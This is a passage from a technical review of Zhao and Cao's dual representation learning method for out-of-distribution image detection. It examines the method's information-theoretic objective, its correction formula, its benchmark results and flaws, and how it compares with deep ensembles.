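Two CIFAR-10 networks that are each 95% accurate each have at least 2.88 bits of information about the label, which has 3.32 bits of entropy, so they share at least 2.43 bits. Pushing this overlap towards zero would make the second network a worse classifier.

Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, had already identified this conflict in a very similar objective for training several networks together. To resolve it, they penalise only the overlap that remains once the label is known, $I(D;C\mid Y)$.

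In the toy dataset the conflict is complete. The head and the label are the same bit, so the overlap with $D$ is simply $I(C;Y)$, and the objective reduces to

$$(1-\alpha)\, I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, it takes these values:

| What $C$ keeps | Weak penalty, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Strong penalty, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 0.166 | −0.366 |
| Head | 0.400 | −0.600 |
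| Head and body | 0.353 | −0.647 |

The best choice is to learn the head again under the weak penalty and to learn nothing under the strong one. No positive values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make learning the body the best choice.

Rame and Cord's remedy removes the conflict, but it wouldn't lead to learning the body here either. The head doesn't vary once the label is known, so the conditional overlap is zero whatever $C$ contains.

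### The better argument: redundant cues

In the dog example, the body is useful for detection because it repeats what the head indicates, even if it adds no further information about the label. Similarly, a check digit adds nothing for someone who already has the correct account number, but it can expose a mistyped one.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, provide a way to keep track of this repetition. They split the information that two sources have about a target into a redundant part $R$, which either source provides, a unique part for each source, and a synergistic part $S$, which appears only when both are known:

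$$I(D,C;Y) = R + U_D + U_C + S$$

The information in a single source is its unique part plus the redundant part, so $I(D;Y) = R + U_D$ and $I(C;Y) = R + U_C$. In the toy dataset, the head and body share 0.531 redundant bits, the head has 0.469 unique bits, and the other two parts are zero, for a total of 1 bit. Zhao and Cao's equation adds the information in each source, so it counts the redundant bits twice.

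Federici and colleagues also rely on redundancy, but for the opposite purpose. Given two views of an object that are equally informative about its label, they keep what the views share and discard the rest, which doesn't help classify the object. But detection depends on whether the views match, and a representation that keeps only their shared content loses the evidence of a mismatch.

How much a redundant cue helps depends on the OOD inputs. Suppose a ten-class network misclassifies some unfamiliar animals because of their heads, and their bodies resemble each of the ten classes equally often. Head and body would then suggest the same class for only 10% of these animals, so comparing the network with a second one that uses the body could reveal most of them. If the unfamiliar animals are wolves, both their heads and their bodies look like those of dogs, so the second network would usually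 make the same mistake as the first.

There is good evidence that ordinary images contain redundant cues. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only one band of spatial frequencies at a time, with bands ranging from coarse shapes to fine detail. People couldn't recognise the pictures that contained only fine detail, but a network trained on them classified about 65% of test images correctly. Accuracy was above 60% for every band they tried.

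Networks trained on whole images don't use all these cues equally. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the low frequencies from test images, a network trained on ordinary photographs fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for a thousand classes. This drop may exaggerate how little the network uses fine detail, because the filtered images look unlike anything in its training set. Still, the network couldn't classify images from fine detail alone, even though that detail was enough to classify most of them.

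Ramesh and colleagues also estimated the redundant and unique parts for pairs of components of CIFAR-10 images, and found very little unique information outside the leading components. This is weaker evidence, because their estimates treat images and labels as jointly Gaussian, although a label is a category. They also set $R$ equal to the smaller of the two sources' information, which makes the weaker source's unique part zero by definition.

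A network may keep some trace of a redundant cue even if it hardly uses it. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one property of an image while a second property matched it in a varying share of images. At most match rates, the second property was harder to recover from a trained AlexNet than from an untrained one, by about the same amount each time. But when the match rate reached 90%, as it does for the body in the toy dataset, the second property was slightly easier to recover after training. A label-trained network may therefore keep more of a very reliable secondary cue than the dog example suggests.

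Training another ordinary classifier may not reliably teach it the neglected cue, because the same bias would favour the head again. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) argues that networks converge on very similar solutions even when their initial weights, settings or architecture change, so training needs to encourage diversity explicitly.

### From the objective to an algorithm

Zhao and Cao don't minimise the overlap $I(D;C)$ directly. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of $C$ given $D$ and the overall distribution of $C$, and they have no formula for the latter. Substituting some chosen distribution $Q(C)$ gives an upper limit:

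$$I(D;C) \le \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P(C\mid D)\,\Vert\,Q(C)\right)\right]$$

But they have no good way to choose $Q(C)$ either. Instead, they build a preference for difference into the formula that produces $C$. The cross-entropy loss replaces the label term, the network's own reduction of the image replaces the compression term, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ disappear. The objective motivates the algorithm but doesn't determine it, so the algorithm might still work despite the objective's problems.

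For a given image, let $d$ be the output of the frozen, label-trained network and $\mu$ the output of the auxiliary network. The method applies softmax directly to these vectors, so each contains one logit per class. Zhao and Cao treat $\mu$ as the centre of a Gaussian cloud of component vectors $v$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They then combine the components using the weights

$$w = 1 - \epsilon\, v^\top d$$

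The inner product $v^\top d$ is large when a component resembles the frozen network's output, so those components get less weight. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the weights positive.

The final representation $c$ is the average of the weighted components:

$$\begin{aligned}
c &= \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\epsilon\, v^\top d)\,v\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[v] - \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[v v^\top]\,d \\
&= \mu - \epsilon\left(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top\right)d \\
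&= \mu - \epsilon\left(\Sigma d + (\mu^\top d)\,\mu\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $(v^\top d)\,v = v v^\top d$. The third uses the standard formula for a random vector, $\mathbb{E}[v v^\top] = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$. The last line multiplies out the brackets. Because the averages have exact formulas, the algorithm never has to generate the components.

One correction, $\Sigma d$, pushes $c$ away from the frozen network's output, after $\Sigma$ has stretched or rotated that output. The other only rescales $\mu$. It appears because the weights average $1-\epsilon\,\mu^\top d$ instead of 1, and dividing by that average would remove it.

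Training has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the ID images, freeze it, and estimate the covariance of its outputs. This serves as $\Sigma$.
2. For each image in a batch, compute $d$ with the frozen network and $\mu$ with the auxiliary network.
3. Combine them into $c$.
4. Apply softmax to $c$, compute the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, and update only the auxiliary network.

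In most of Zhao and Cao's experiments, both networks are ResNet-18s, each trained for 200 passes through the data, with $\epsilon = 0.001$.

As an example with three classes, take $\mu = (2,1,0)$, $d = (4,1,0)$ and the identity matrix for $\Sigma$. Then $\Sigma d = (4,1,0)$. The inner product $\mu^\top d$ is $2\times4 + 1\times1 = 9$, so the second correction is $9\mu = (18,9,0)$. The two corrections add up to $(22,10,0)$, and multiplying by 0.001 gives

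$$c = (2,1,0) - (0.022,\,0.010,\,0) = (1.978,\,0.990,\,0)$$

### Can so small a change force different features?

In this example, the correction lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.662. The auxiliary network could cancel this change without using a different part of the image, by producing logits of about $(2.022, 1.010, 0)$, an increase of roughly 1%.

An auxiliary network that exactly copied the frozen one would barely raise the loss either. Suppose both networks give a dog the logits $(8,2,1)$. With the identity matrix again, $c$ is $0.93\,d$, or $(7.44, 1.86, 0.93)$. The top probability drops from 0.997 to 0.995, and the loss rises from 0.0034 to 0.0052.

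The copy can avoid most of that penalty. The auxiliary network can subtract 6.27 from all three logits, which leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged. Its output is then $(1.73, -4.27, -5.27)$, which makes $\mu^\top d$ almost zero and removes the second correction. The first correction lowers the largest logit by only 0.008, and the top probability returns to 0.997. Real logits may vary more than the identity matrix implies, but even ten times the variance would raise that correction to only 0.08, which is small compared with the top logit's lead of 6 over the next.

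A larger problem is that the formula depends only on $\mu$ and $d$, not on which part of the image produced them. For an ordinary dog, a network that uses the head and a network that uses the body can produce the same $\mu$, in which case they get the same $c$ and the same loss. The formula penalises similar outputs, but two networks that classify ID images correctly will have fairly similar outputs whatever features they use.

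*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that two classifiers can disagree on every input and still rely on the same features. For example, one could predict "cat" whenever the other predicts "dog", with both using only the animal's head.

Even comparing whole representations can be misleading. Hermann and Lampinen trained one network to output both an easy feature and a hard one. Its representations closely resembled those of a network trained with a highly predictive easy feature, even though the first network had also learned the hard one.

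Zhao and Cao defend the small coefficient $\epsilon$ by analogy with adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that change a network's prediction. They argue that a small $\epsilon$ is likewise enough to make $c$ differ significantly from $d$, and that a large one would make $c$ unstable.

The analogy is weak because the two changes happen at opposite ends of the network. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. If a logit depended on each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, moving every number by 0.01 in the right direction would change the logit by about 3, and later layers can amplify such a change. Zhao and Cao's correction comes after the last layer, where only softmax follows, so no later layer can amplify a change of 0.022 in a logit.

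They are right that a large $\epsilon$ causes problems. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the copy's logits of $(8,2,1)$ would become $(-48,-12,-6)$, which ranks the correct class last. In their experiments, detection improved gradually as $\epsilon$ rose from zero, but the benefit shrank sharply above 0.01. So the correction may well affect training usefully. Even a small pressure can determine which of several equally well-fitting solutions training reaches, as weight decay does. But the correction can favour the body over the head only if it treats them differently, and this formula treats them the same when they lead to the same output.

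Other methods make the second network differ from the first by changing the second network's inputs. Morwani and colleagues find the main input directions that the first network's first layer uses, remove those directions from every training input, and train a second network on what remains. For example, if each input had one number for the head and one for the body, and the first network used only the head, the second network would receive only the body. They prove that the two networks rely on different features, but only for a simplified model of the data and networks with one hidden layer.

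*Agree to Disagree* (2022) instead adds OOD images and trains networks to agree on the training images and disagree on the OOD ones. If the OOD images show dog-like heads on other bodies, a network that uses the head and one that uses the body can meet both requirements. The method can fail when the OOD images are easy to tell apart from the training images, because a network can then learn to recognise the OOD images and change its answer only for them.

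Zhao and Cao's method is easier to use because it needs no such images. But if the head and body match in every training image, nothing in those images or their labels favours the body.

### The averaged score

To score an input, Zhao and Cao average the two networks' softmax probabilities for each class and take the largest average:

$$S(x) = \max_y \frac{p_y(c) + p_y(d)}{2}$$

Here $p_y(c)$ and $p_y(d)$ are the probabilities of class $y$ from the auxiliary and frozen networks. The score is the MSP of the averaged probabilities, which also give the class prediction for ID images.

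The table shows made-up probabilities for the classes dog, cat and bag. The frozen network gives the same probabilities to a real dog and to an OOD object with a dog-like head:

| | Frozen network | Auxiliary network | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.96, 0.025, 0.015 | 0.96 |
| OOD object | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.53, 0.015, 0.455 | 0.53 |

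The frozen network alone can't separate these inputs, since its MSP is 0.98 for both, but the combined score separates them easily. If the auxiliary network had given the object the same probabilities as it gave the dog, the combined score would have been 0.96 for both.

The auxiliary network doesn't have to recognise the bag for the score to be low. If it gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, the object would still score only 0.54. But a blurred photograph of a real dog might get a probability of 0.53 from both networks, and so the same score as the OOD object, because the average doesn't show whether the networks confidently disagree or agree but are uncertain.

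The second cue also has to be fairly reliable. In the toy dataset, suppose the frozen network classifies animals by the head with complete confidence, while the auxiliary network gives the probabilities that the body alone justifies, 0.9 and 0.1. A dog with a typical body scores (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. A dog with a cat-like body scores 0.55, the same as an unfamiliar animal with a dog-like head and a cat-like body.

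If every OOD input is like that animal, the AUROC is 95%, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for the frozen network alone. But FPR95 is 100%, because one in ten real animals also scores 0.55, so a threshold low enough to accept 95% of ID inputs accepts every OOD input too. FPR95 would improve in this example only if the body matched the head in at least 95% of ID images. A feature can therefore be too weakly related to the label to help much at a practical threshold.

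An improvement from combining two scores doesn't prove that the second one contributes the intended information. De la Jara and colleagues ran controls for their layer-by-layer surprise measure. They replaced it with random noise, keeping everything else the same, and the noise improved none of the 24 combinations of network and benchmark. When they first added a different distance score, average FPR95 fell by 3.12 points, and adding their own measure afterwards lowered it by another 2.71 points.

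For Zhao and Cao's method, the natural control is an auxiliary network trained with $\epsilon = 0$. The formula then gives $c = \mu$, and the method averages two independently trained classifiers. These classifiers may both rely on the head and still disagree about some strange inputs, so only an improvement over this pair can be attributed to the correction.

### The cost, and when Zhao and Cao expect it to fail

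Zhao and Cao acknowledge that the extra network requires more computation. If both networks are the same size, training them and scoring an input each take roughly twice as much computation as with one network. The correction itself adds very little, since for ten classes it requires only a ten-by-ten matrix and a few multiplications. The original classifier stays unchanged, so a developer could keep using it for labels and use the pair only for detection.

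They also say the method may fail when the training images contain little information about the label and a lot of unrelated information. The frozen network may then have already used everything relevant, leaving the auxiliary network with nothing to learn. This could happen with X-rays in which one small lesion is the only sign of a disease.

Taken literally, this condition would wrongly exclude cases like the toy dataset, where the head provides all the label information but the body can still reveal a mismatched animal. The X-rays are difficult because they contain no second cue. An auxiliary network would have to rely on the same lesion, so it would tend to make the same mistake as the first network when an unfamiliar disease produced a similar lesion.

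## What did the dual representation experiments show?

DRL had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline in all 16 of Zhao and Cao's comparisons, which used two training sets and eight OOD datasets. The average gain was about three points for one training set and just under two for the other. This is a real improvement for a method that needs no OOD examples, but the experiments don't show whether weakly label-related features produced it.

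The results first appeared in June 2022 in Zhao and Cao's *Label and Distribution-discriminative Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The journal version followed in 2023 with further comparisons and the same averages for DRL.

### The design and the main results

Zhao and Cao trained their pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes. For Mini-ImageNet, they used images of 224 by 224 pixels. The OOD datasets were CIFAR-100, sets of bird, dog, pet (cat and dog), flower and texture images, and two general object collections, Caltech-256 and COCO. They averaged the results over five trials.

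No method saw OOD images in training. Mahalanobis distance normally uses some to decide how much weight each layer deserves, so Zhao and Cao simply added up the layers' scores. They also compared DRL with "retraining" methods, which change how the classifier itself learns. The averages over the eight OOD datasets, in per cent, were:

| Training data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, best retraining method | AUROC, DRL | FPR95, best retraining method | FPR95, DRL |
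|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 75.2 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

DRL had the best average AUROC on both training sets but not the best FPR95. The lowest FPR95 on each came from a method that rotates the training images and trains the network to predict both the rotation and the class. At the usual threshold, DRL accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images as in-distribution when trained on CIFAR-10 and about five-sixths when trained on Mini-ImageNet.

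DRL also does better on a third metric, detection error, with 22.5% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Cao define it as the share of inputs misclassified when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, that would be the average of 5% (ID images rejected) and 65% (OOD images accepted), or 35%. The reported figure probably comes from the best threshold for each dataset, which can't be chosen without OOD examples.

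DRL was more consistent than the post-hoc detectors. In the 2022 version's results, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 80.0% on CIFAR-10, less than two points behind DRL, but only 73.2% on Mini-ImageNet, where plain softmax did better. The energy score was below softmax on both datasets.

The retraining methods look surprisingly weak. In the 2022 version, four of the five had a lower average AUROC on CIFAR-10 than the softmax baseline. One of the four was the rotation method, at 78.1%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested rotation prediction on CIFAR-10 with their own near-OOD datasets, it reached 92.7%, compared with 88.0% for softmax. The difference may come from the implementation or from the choice of OOD datasets, which has a serious flaw.

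### Dogs as out-of-distribution inputs

CIFAR-10 includes bird, cat and dog classes. Of the eight OOD datasets, one contains only birds, one only dogs, and one only cats and dogs. Zhao and Cao call the bird photographs "near" OOD because some of their classes resemble CIFAR-10's, and they don't report removing overlapping classes. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scenes from their CIFAR-10 tests because of overlap.

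The photographs come from other sources, but the argument for DRL concerns new classes, and birds, cats and dogs are already classes in CIFAR-10. An ideal detector of new classes would separate the other five datasets perfectly and score these birds, cats and dogs just like the ones in CIFAR-10. Its AUROC would be 100% on five datasets and 50% on three, for an average of 81.3%. DRL's average is 81.9%, so it would beat the ideal detector on this benchmark.

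The results for individual datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, show where DRL gained most:

| OOD dataset | Softmax | Mahalanobis | DRL | DRL's gain over softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 68.0 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 5.1 |
| Pets | 62.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 | 4.9 |
| Textures | 89.4 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 3.2 |
| Flowers | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 2.5 |
| Birds | 61.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 2.2 |
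| Caltech-256 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 2.0 |
| COCO | 87.3 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 1.9 |

The two largest gains are on dogs and pets. Zhao and Cao's explanation predicts the opposite, because the two networks should agree about a real dog. Something else, such as the photographs' source or how they were shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, must have made DRL less confident about them.

Caltech-256 and COCO also contain some CIFAR-10 classes, including dogs and horses. On the remaining datasets, CIFAR-100, flowers and textures, DRL averaged 91.1% and softmax 88.2%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the overlap. CIFAR-100 is the cleanest test of the three because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it and CIFAR-10 are subsets of the same larger collection, and their pictures therefore differ mainly in what they show. DRL's gain there was 2.5 points.

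Mini-ImageNet has a similar problem. The dog dataset and Mini-ImageNet both take their photographs from ImageNet, and both include breeds such as the malamute. A malamute can therefore count as familiar in one set and unfamiliar in the other.

### Is DRL better than two ordinary networks?

DRL averages the predictions of two networks, which can improve detection even if nothing makes the networks differ. Zhao and Cao therefore compared it with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. On both training sets, ensembles with more networks had higher AUROC, and ensembles of five came close to DRL. Adding adversarial images to the ensembles' training helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on Mini-ImageNet.

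On these figures, DRL detects slightly better with two networks than an ensemble does with five, which would mean 60% less computation per input. But the ensembles nearly matched it without any term that makes their members differ. Five random starts may be enough for some member to learn the neglected features, or averaging may improve the scores for a different reason. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

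The more informative control is DRL with $\epsilon = 0$, which removes the correction and leaves an ordinary pair of networks. The full method detected out-of-distribution inputs better than this pair, so the correction seems to help.

How much it adds is harder to say, because Zhao and Cao report the results for different values of $\epsilon$ only as plotted points. Those results are on the same OOD datasets as the main results, so if they picked $\epsilon = 0.001$ because it did well there, the main results are slightly too favourable to DRL. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing such constants on separate OOD images, from classes that the tests don't include.

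Another experiment by Zhao and Cao gives a rough idea of how much the correction matters. Part of the correction multiplies the frozen network's output by a covariance matrix estimated from training data. They replaced this matrix with the identity matrix and with two kinds of random matrix. Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed between 80.7% and 81.9%. The estimated matrix did best and the random matrices did worst.

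Zhao and Cao read this as evidence that the method isn't sensitive to the choice of matrix. But it is also a problem for their explanation. A random matrix generally turns the frozen network's output into an arbitrary direction, so subtracting the transformed output no longer pushes the auxiliary network away from the frozen one. Yet DRL with a random matrix kept at least 2.0 of its 3.2 points of improvement over softmax. Most of the improvement therefore came from either averaging two networks or the other part of the correction, which only rescales the auxiliary network's output.

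Rescaling might affect the results on its own. LogitNorm, which trains a single network on logit vectors of fixed length, raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 92.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. DRL's rescaling is much weaker at $\epsilon = 0.001$, but a gain over $\epsilon = 0$ could still come from less extreme outputs rather than different features.

### Each network alone

Zhao and Cao also tested the two representations separately on CIFAR-10. The auxiliary network was slightly better at detection and slightly worse at classification than the frozen one. Using both networks together gave better results on both tasks than using either alone. They conclude that the representations are complementary.

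The small trade-off fits their account, since a network that relied on weaker cues would probably classify a little less accurately. But any two networks that make different mistakes, including two ordinary ones, are complementary in this sense. The experiments should have compared the pair with a pair trained at $\epsilon = 0$ on the same measures.

The choice of auxiliary architecture made more difference than the covariance matrix. With auxiliary networks other than ResNet-18, average AUROC ranged from 80.0% to 82.7%, a spread nearly as large as DRL's advantage over softmax. A different architecture may extract different features, but it may also be a better or worse classifier, so we can't tell from these results which features matter.

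### Calibration

The pair was also much better calibrated than either network. Zhao and Cao measured this with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts ID images into 20 bins by the probability of the predicted class and compares that probability with the actual accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{20} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

$n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Each network alone was overconfident, while DRL was nearly perfectly calibrated.

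Averaging two ordinary networks can produce the same effect. Suppose each network labels 95 of 100 images correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Each has an ECE of 0.04. If they make their five mistakes on different images, they agree on 90 images, all correctly, and disagree on ten. On those ten, the averaged top probability is about 0.5, and choosing between the two answers at random is right half the time. The ECE of the pair is about 0.009. Better calibration shows that the networks make different mistakes on ID images, but it doesn't show why they do.

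### The heat maps

The most direct evidence for the head-and-body account is a set of heat maps that Zhao and Cao made with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of a class score to highlight the image regions that contributed to it. For a malamute, the frozen network's map highlights the head and the auxiliary network's map highlights the body. The two networks' maps also highlight different regions in several other images.

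These images illustrate the idea but can't establish that it holds in general, because they are a handful of selected examples, with no measurement over the whole test set. There are also no maps for two networks both trained at $\epsilon = 0$, and those maps might differ as much as these do because of the networks' random initializations.

A heat map also shows only where a network finds evidence and doesn't measure how closely that evidence is related to the label. The body might predict "malamute" as well as the head does, and then it would be wrong to call the body weakly label-related. To measure this, one would have to cover the head or the body in many images, train a network on the parts left visible, and check how accurately it classifies the images.

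### Errors in the reported figures

Some of the published figures need correcting before anyone relies on small differences. For networks trained on Mini-ImageNet, the journal version ranks DRL second on birds and textures, but its table shows DRL third on both. This doesn't affect the averages.

The standard deviations are a bigger problem. The softmax baseline has the same eight values over the OOD datasets whether the training set is CIFAR-10 or Mini-ImageNet (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.7, 0.6, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1), and DRL's values also match across the two training sets. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this by chance, so at least one set of values is probably a copying error.

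The 2022 version also reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for ODIN and the energy score on every dataset. That would make sense if all five trials used one trained network, because neither score involves any randomness. But the softmax baseline has no randomness either, and it supposedly used the same networks. So it is unclear what varied between trials, and whether a gain of one or two points is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

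### Later benchmarks and follow-ups

DRL's 81.9% can't be compared directly with results on newer benchmarks, which use different OOD datasets. Each method's gain over softmax is a slightly fairer comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance gained 2.6 points on near-OOD datasets without extra training, while LogitNorm gained 4.3 and rotation prediction 4.7. DRL gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, one of the two datasets in that near-OOD group. By this rough standard, DRL was useful but not exceptional, even in 2023.

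Gains on CIFAR-10 often fail to carry over to larger datasets. On the full ImageNet, rotation prediction beat softmax by only 0.5 points on near-OOD inputs, and nearest-neighbour distance was 4.9 points worse than softmax. DRL's smaller gain on Mini-ImageNet (1.7 points) may fit this pattern, but Zhao and Cao didn't test DRL on all thousand ImageNet classes.

No one seems to have independently replicated DRL. Zhang and colleagues didn't include it among their nearly 40 methods. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also omits it from a list of 22 earlier methods, although most of those are post-hoc detectors. *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection* uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method, Distributional Representation Learning. That method makes the features follow a chosen mixture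 of distributions, so its results are not evidence about dual representations.

The closest follow-up, by the same lead authors, is *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Regaining Lost Clues (Abstract Reprint)* (Zhao, Cao and Yu, 2025). It extends the idea from two networks to a chain of transformers, each meant to recover label information that the earlier ones discarded. It reports clear improvements over previous detectors, but on tabular data, so it does not replicate the image results. Tabular data could be better for testing the theory, because each column is a separate feature whose relation to the label is easy to measure. *Distilling the unknown to unveil certainty*, by Zhao, Cao and colleagues, instead extracts OOD-sensitive information from an existing network to build a classifier that separates ID from OOD inputs.

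### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test needs images in which the strong and weak cues are known. The images that Shah and colleagues made by joining a digit to a vehicle would work, since ordinary networks use only the digit. After training and freezing one such network, researchers could train three auxiliary networks from the same random start, with the training images in the same order:

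- one with $\epsilon = 0$
- one with $\epsilon = 0.001$, as in DRL
- one with $\epsilon = 0.001$, but with each image's frozen output replaced by the frozen output for another image of the same class.

The third network would receive a correction of about the same size, but it would no longer match the individual image. If the third network did as well as the second, the benefit wouldn't depend on complementing the features the frozen network had extracted from that image. Training a fourth auxiliary network on the vehicles alone would show the most that the weak cue could help.

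Shuffling the vehicles between test images would then show whether each auxiliary network had learned to use them. Some OOD images should pair a familiar digit with an unfamiliar object, and others should pair it with the vehicle from the wrong class. If Zhao and Cao's explanation is right, DRL's auxiliary network will rely on vehicles more than the $\epsilon = 0$ network does, and DRL's advantage in detection will grow with that reliance. If detection improves even though neither network uses the vehicles, the method works but the explanation is wrong.

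## Does an ensemble of independent networks do the same job?

An ensemble of independently trained networks usually detects OOD inputs better than a single network does. But members that start from different random weights don't reliably learn different cues, and averaging their outputs can improve detection even when they all use the same ones. An ensemble can thus provide some of DRL's benefit without learning the weakly label-related features that Zhao and Cao want the second network to learn. In their tests, an ensemble of five ordinary networks nearly matched DRL.

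A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, contains several networks with the same architecture and training data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax probabilities.

### How disagreement becomes a score

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a standard formula that splits the entropy of the averaged probabilities into two parts. If network $m$ of $M$ gives the probabilities $p^{(m)}$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

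$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(m)}\,\Vert\,\bar p\right)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first part is the uncertainty of a typical member. The second is the average divergence of the members from their shared average, and it is zero only if they all give the same probabilities. For two networks and two classes, in bits:

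| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The first, third and fourth rows all average to 0.5 and 0.5, so DRL would give them the same score. Measuring disagreement separates the first row, where the networks confidently predict different labels, from the other two, where the networks are all uncertain.

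The usual argument for using disagreement as an OOD score is that the training data force the networks to agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. The networks will disagree about an unfamiliar object with a dog-like head only if at least one of them relies on something other than the head.

### The multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give a theory of how networks with different random initial weights could learn different cues. Their example is a car, which a network could recognise by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs show all three, but some angles hide one or more.

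In their simplest version, each of two classes has two cues. Both cues appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10% and only the second in the remaining 10%. Training then proceeds in two stages:

1. The network quickly picks up one cue for each class, depending on its random start. That is enough to classify 90% of the training images, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.
2. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other cue, so it memorises them from incidental noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%.

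If a network is equally likely to learn either cue for a given class, two independent networks learn different cues half the time. With five networks, the chance that all of them learn the same cue is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. The averaged ensemble can then classify nearly all the images that show only one cue.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of convolutional units and a smoothed version of ReLU. It assumes many classes, cues that point in perpendicular directions, and a small share $\mu$ of images in which one of the two cues is nearly absent. A single network misclassifies between 0.49$\mu$ and 0.51$\mu$ of test images, while an ensemble misclassifies at most 0.001$\mu$.

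The two cues must also be similar in strength. One can be consistently stronger, but only by a limited factor, so that the random initialization can still determine which one a network learns. In the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, the digit was so much easier to learn that every network used it, so all five networks in an ensemble would learn the same cue. An ensemble would pick up the dog's body only if that cue were strong enough for some networks to learn it instead of the head.

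Allen-Zhu and Li prove a result about test accuracy, and its implications for OOD detection depend on how often familiar images lack a cue. Suppose every OOD object shows exactly one familiar cue, and an ensemble has learned both. The ensemble would treat a headless dog and an unfamiliar object with a dog's body the same way. With the 80/10/10 split, accepting 95% of familiar images means accepting three-quarters of those with a single cue. The ensemble would then accept about three-quarters of the OOD objects too, giving an FPR95 of about 75%. If fewer than 5% of familiar images lacked a cue, the ensemble could reject all these objects.

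Experiments on real images support parts of the theory. On CIFAR-100, Allen-Zhu and Li compared several ways of training ResNet-34 networks:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% |
| Ten networks trained separately, then averaged | 76.9% |
| Ten networks trained together as one sum | 68.9% |
| One network trained to match the averaged ten | 73.7% |

The third row shows that the extra parameters alone don't explain the ensemble's advantage. The fourth shows that a single network can learn some of what the ensemble has learned if its training targets require it. According to the theory, this is because the ensemble's probabilities still reflect cues that individual networks missed, whereas training on ordinary labels doesn't push a network to learn a second cue once the first is enough to predict the label.

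In another test, they trained networks on only an eighth of the channels of an intermediate layer. For one ResNet, single-network accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This is good evidence that the channels contain redundant cues, but weaker evidence that random starts alone would lead networks to find them, because withholding channels forces a network to use whatever is left. Heat maps of car photographs also highlight different parts for different networks, but there are only a few examples.

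Ensembles don't improve accuracy on all data. On artificial inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions, with no separate cues for the networks to find, averaging networks that started from different random weights usually made little difference.

### Are the features really different?

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, argue that separately trained networks learn almost the same features in different coordinates. They measure this with a Self-Coupling Index, which they compute as follows:

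1. Take the penultimate features of two networks for a few training images, more than the number of classes but fewer than the number of features.
2. Use these images to fit a linear transformation and a shift that turn the second network's features into the first's.
3. Apply the same transformation to the second network's features for all the test images, both ID and OOD.
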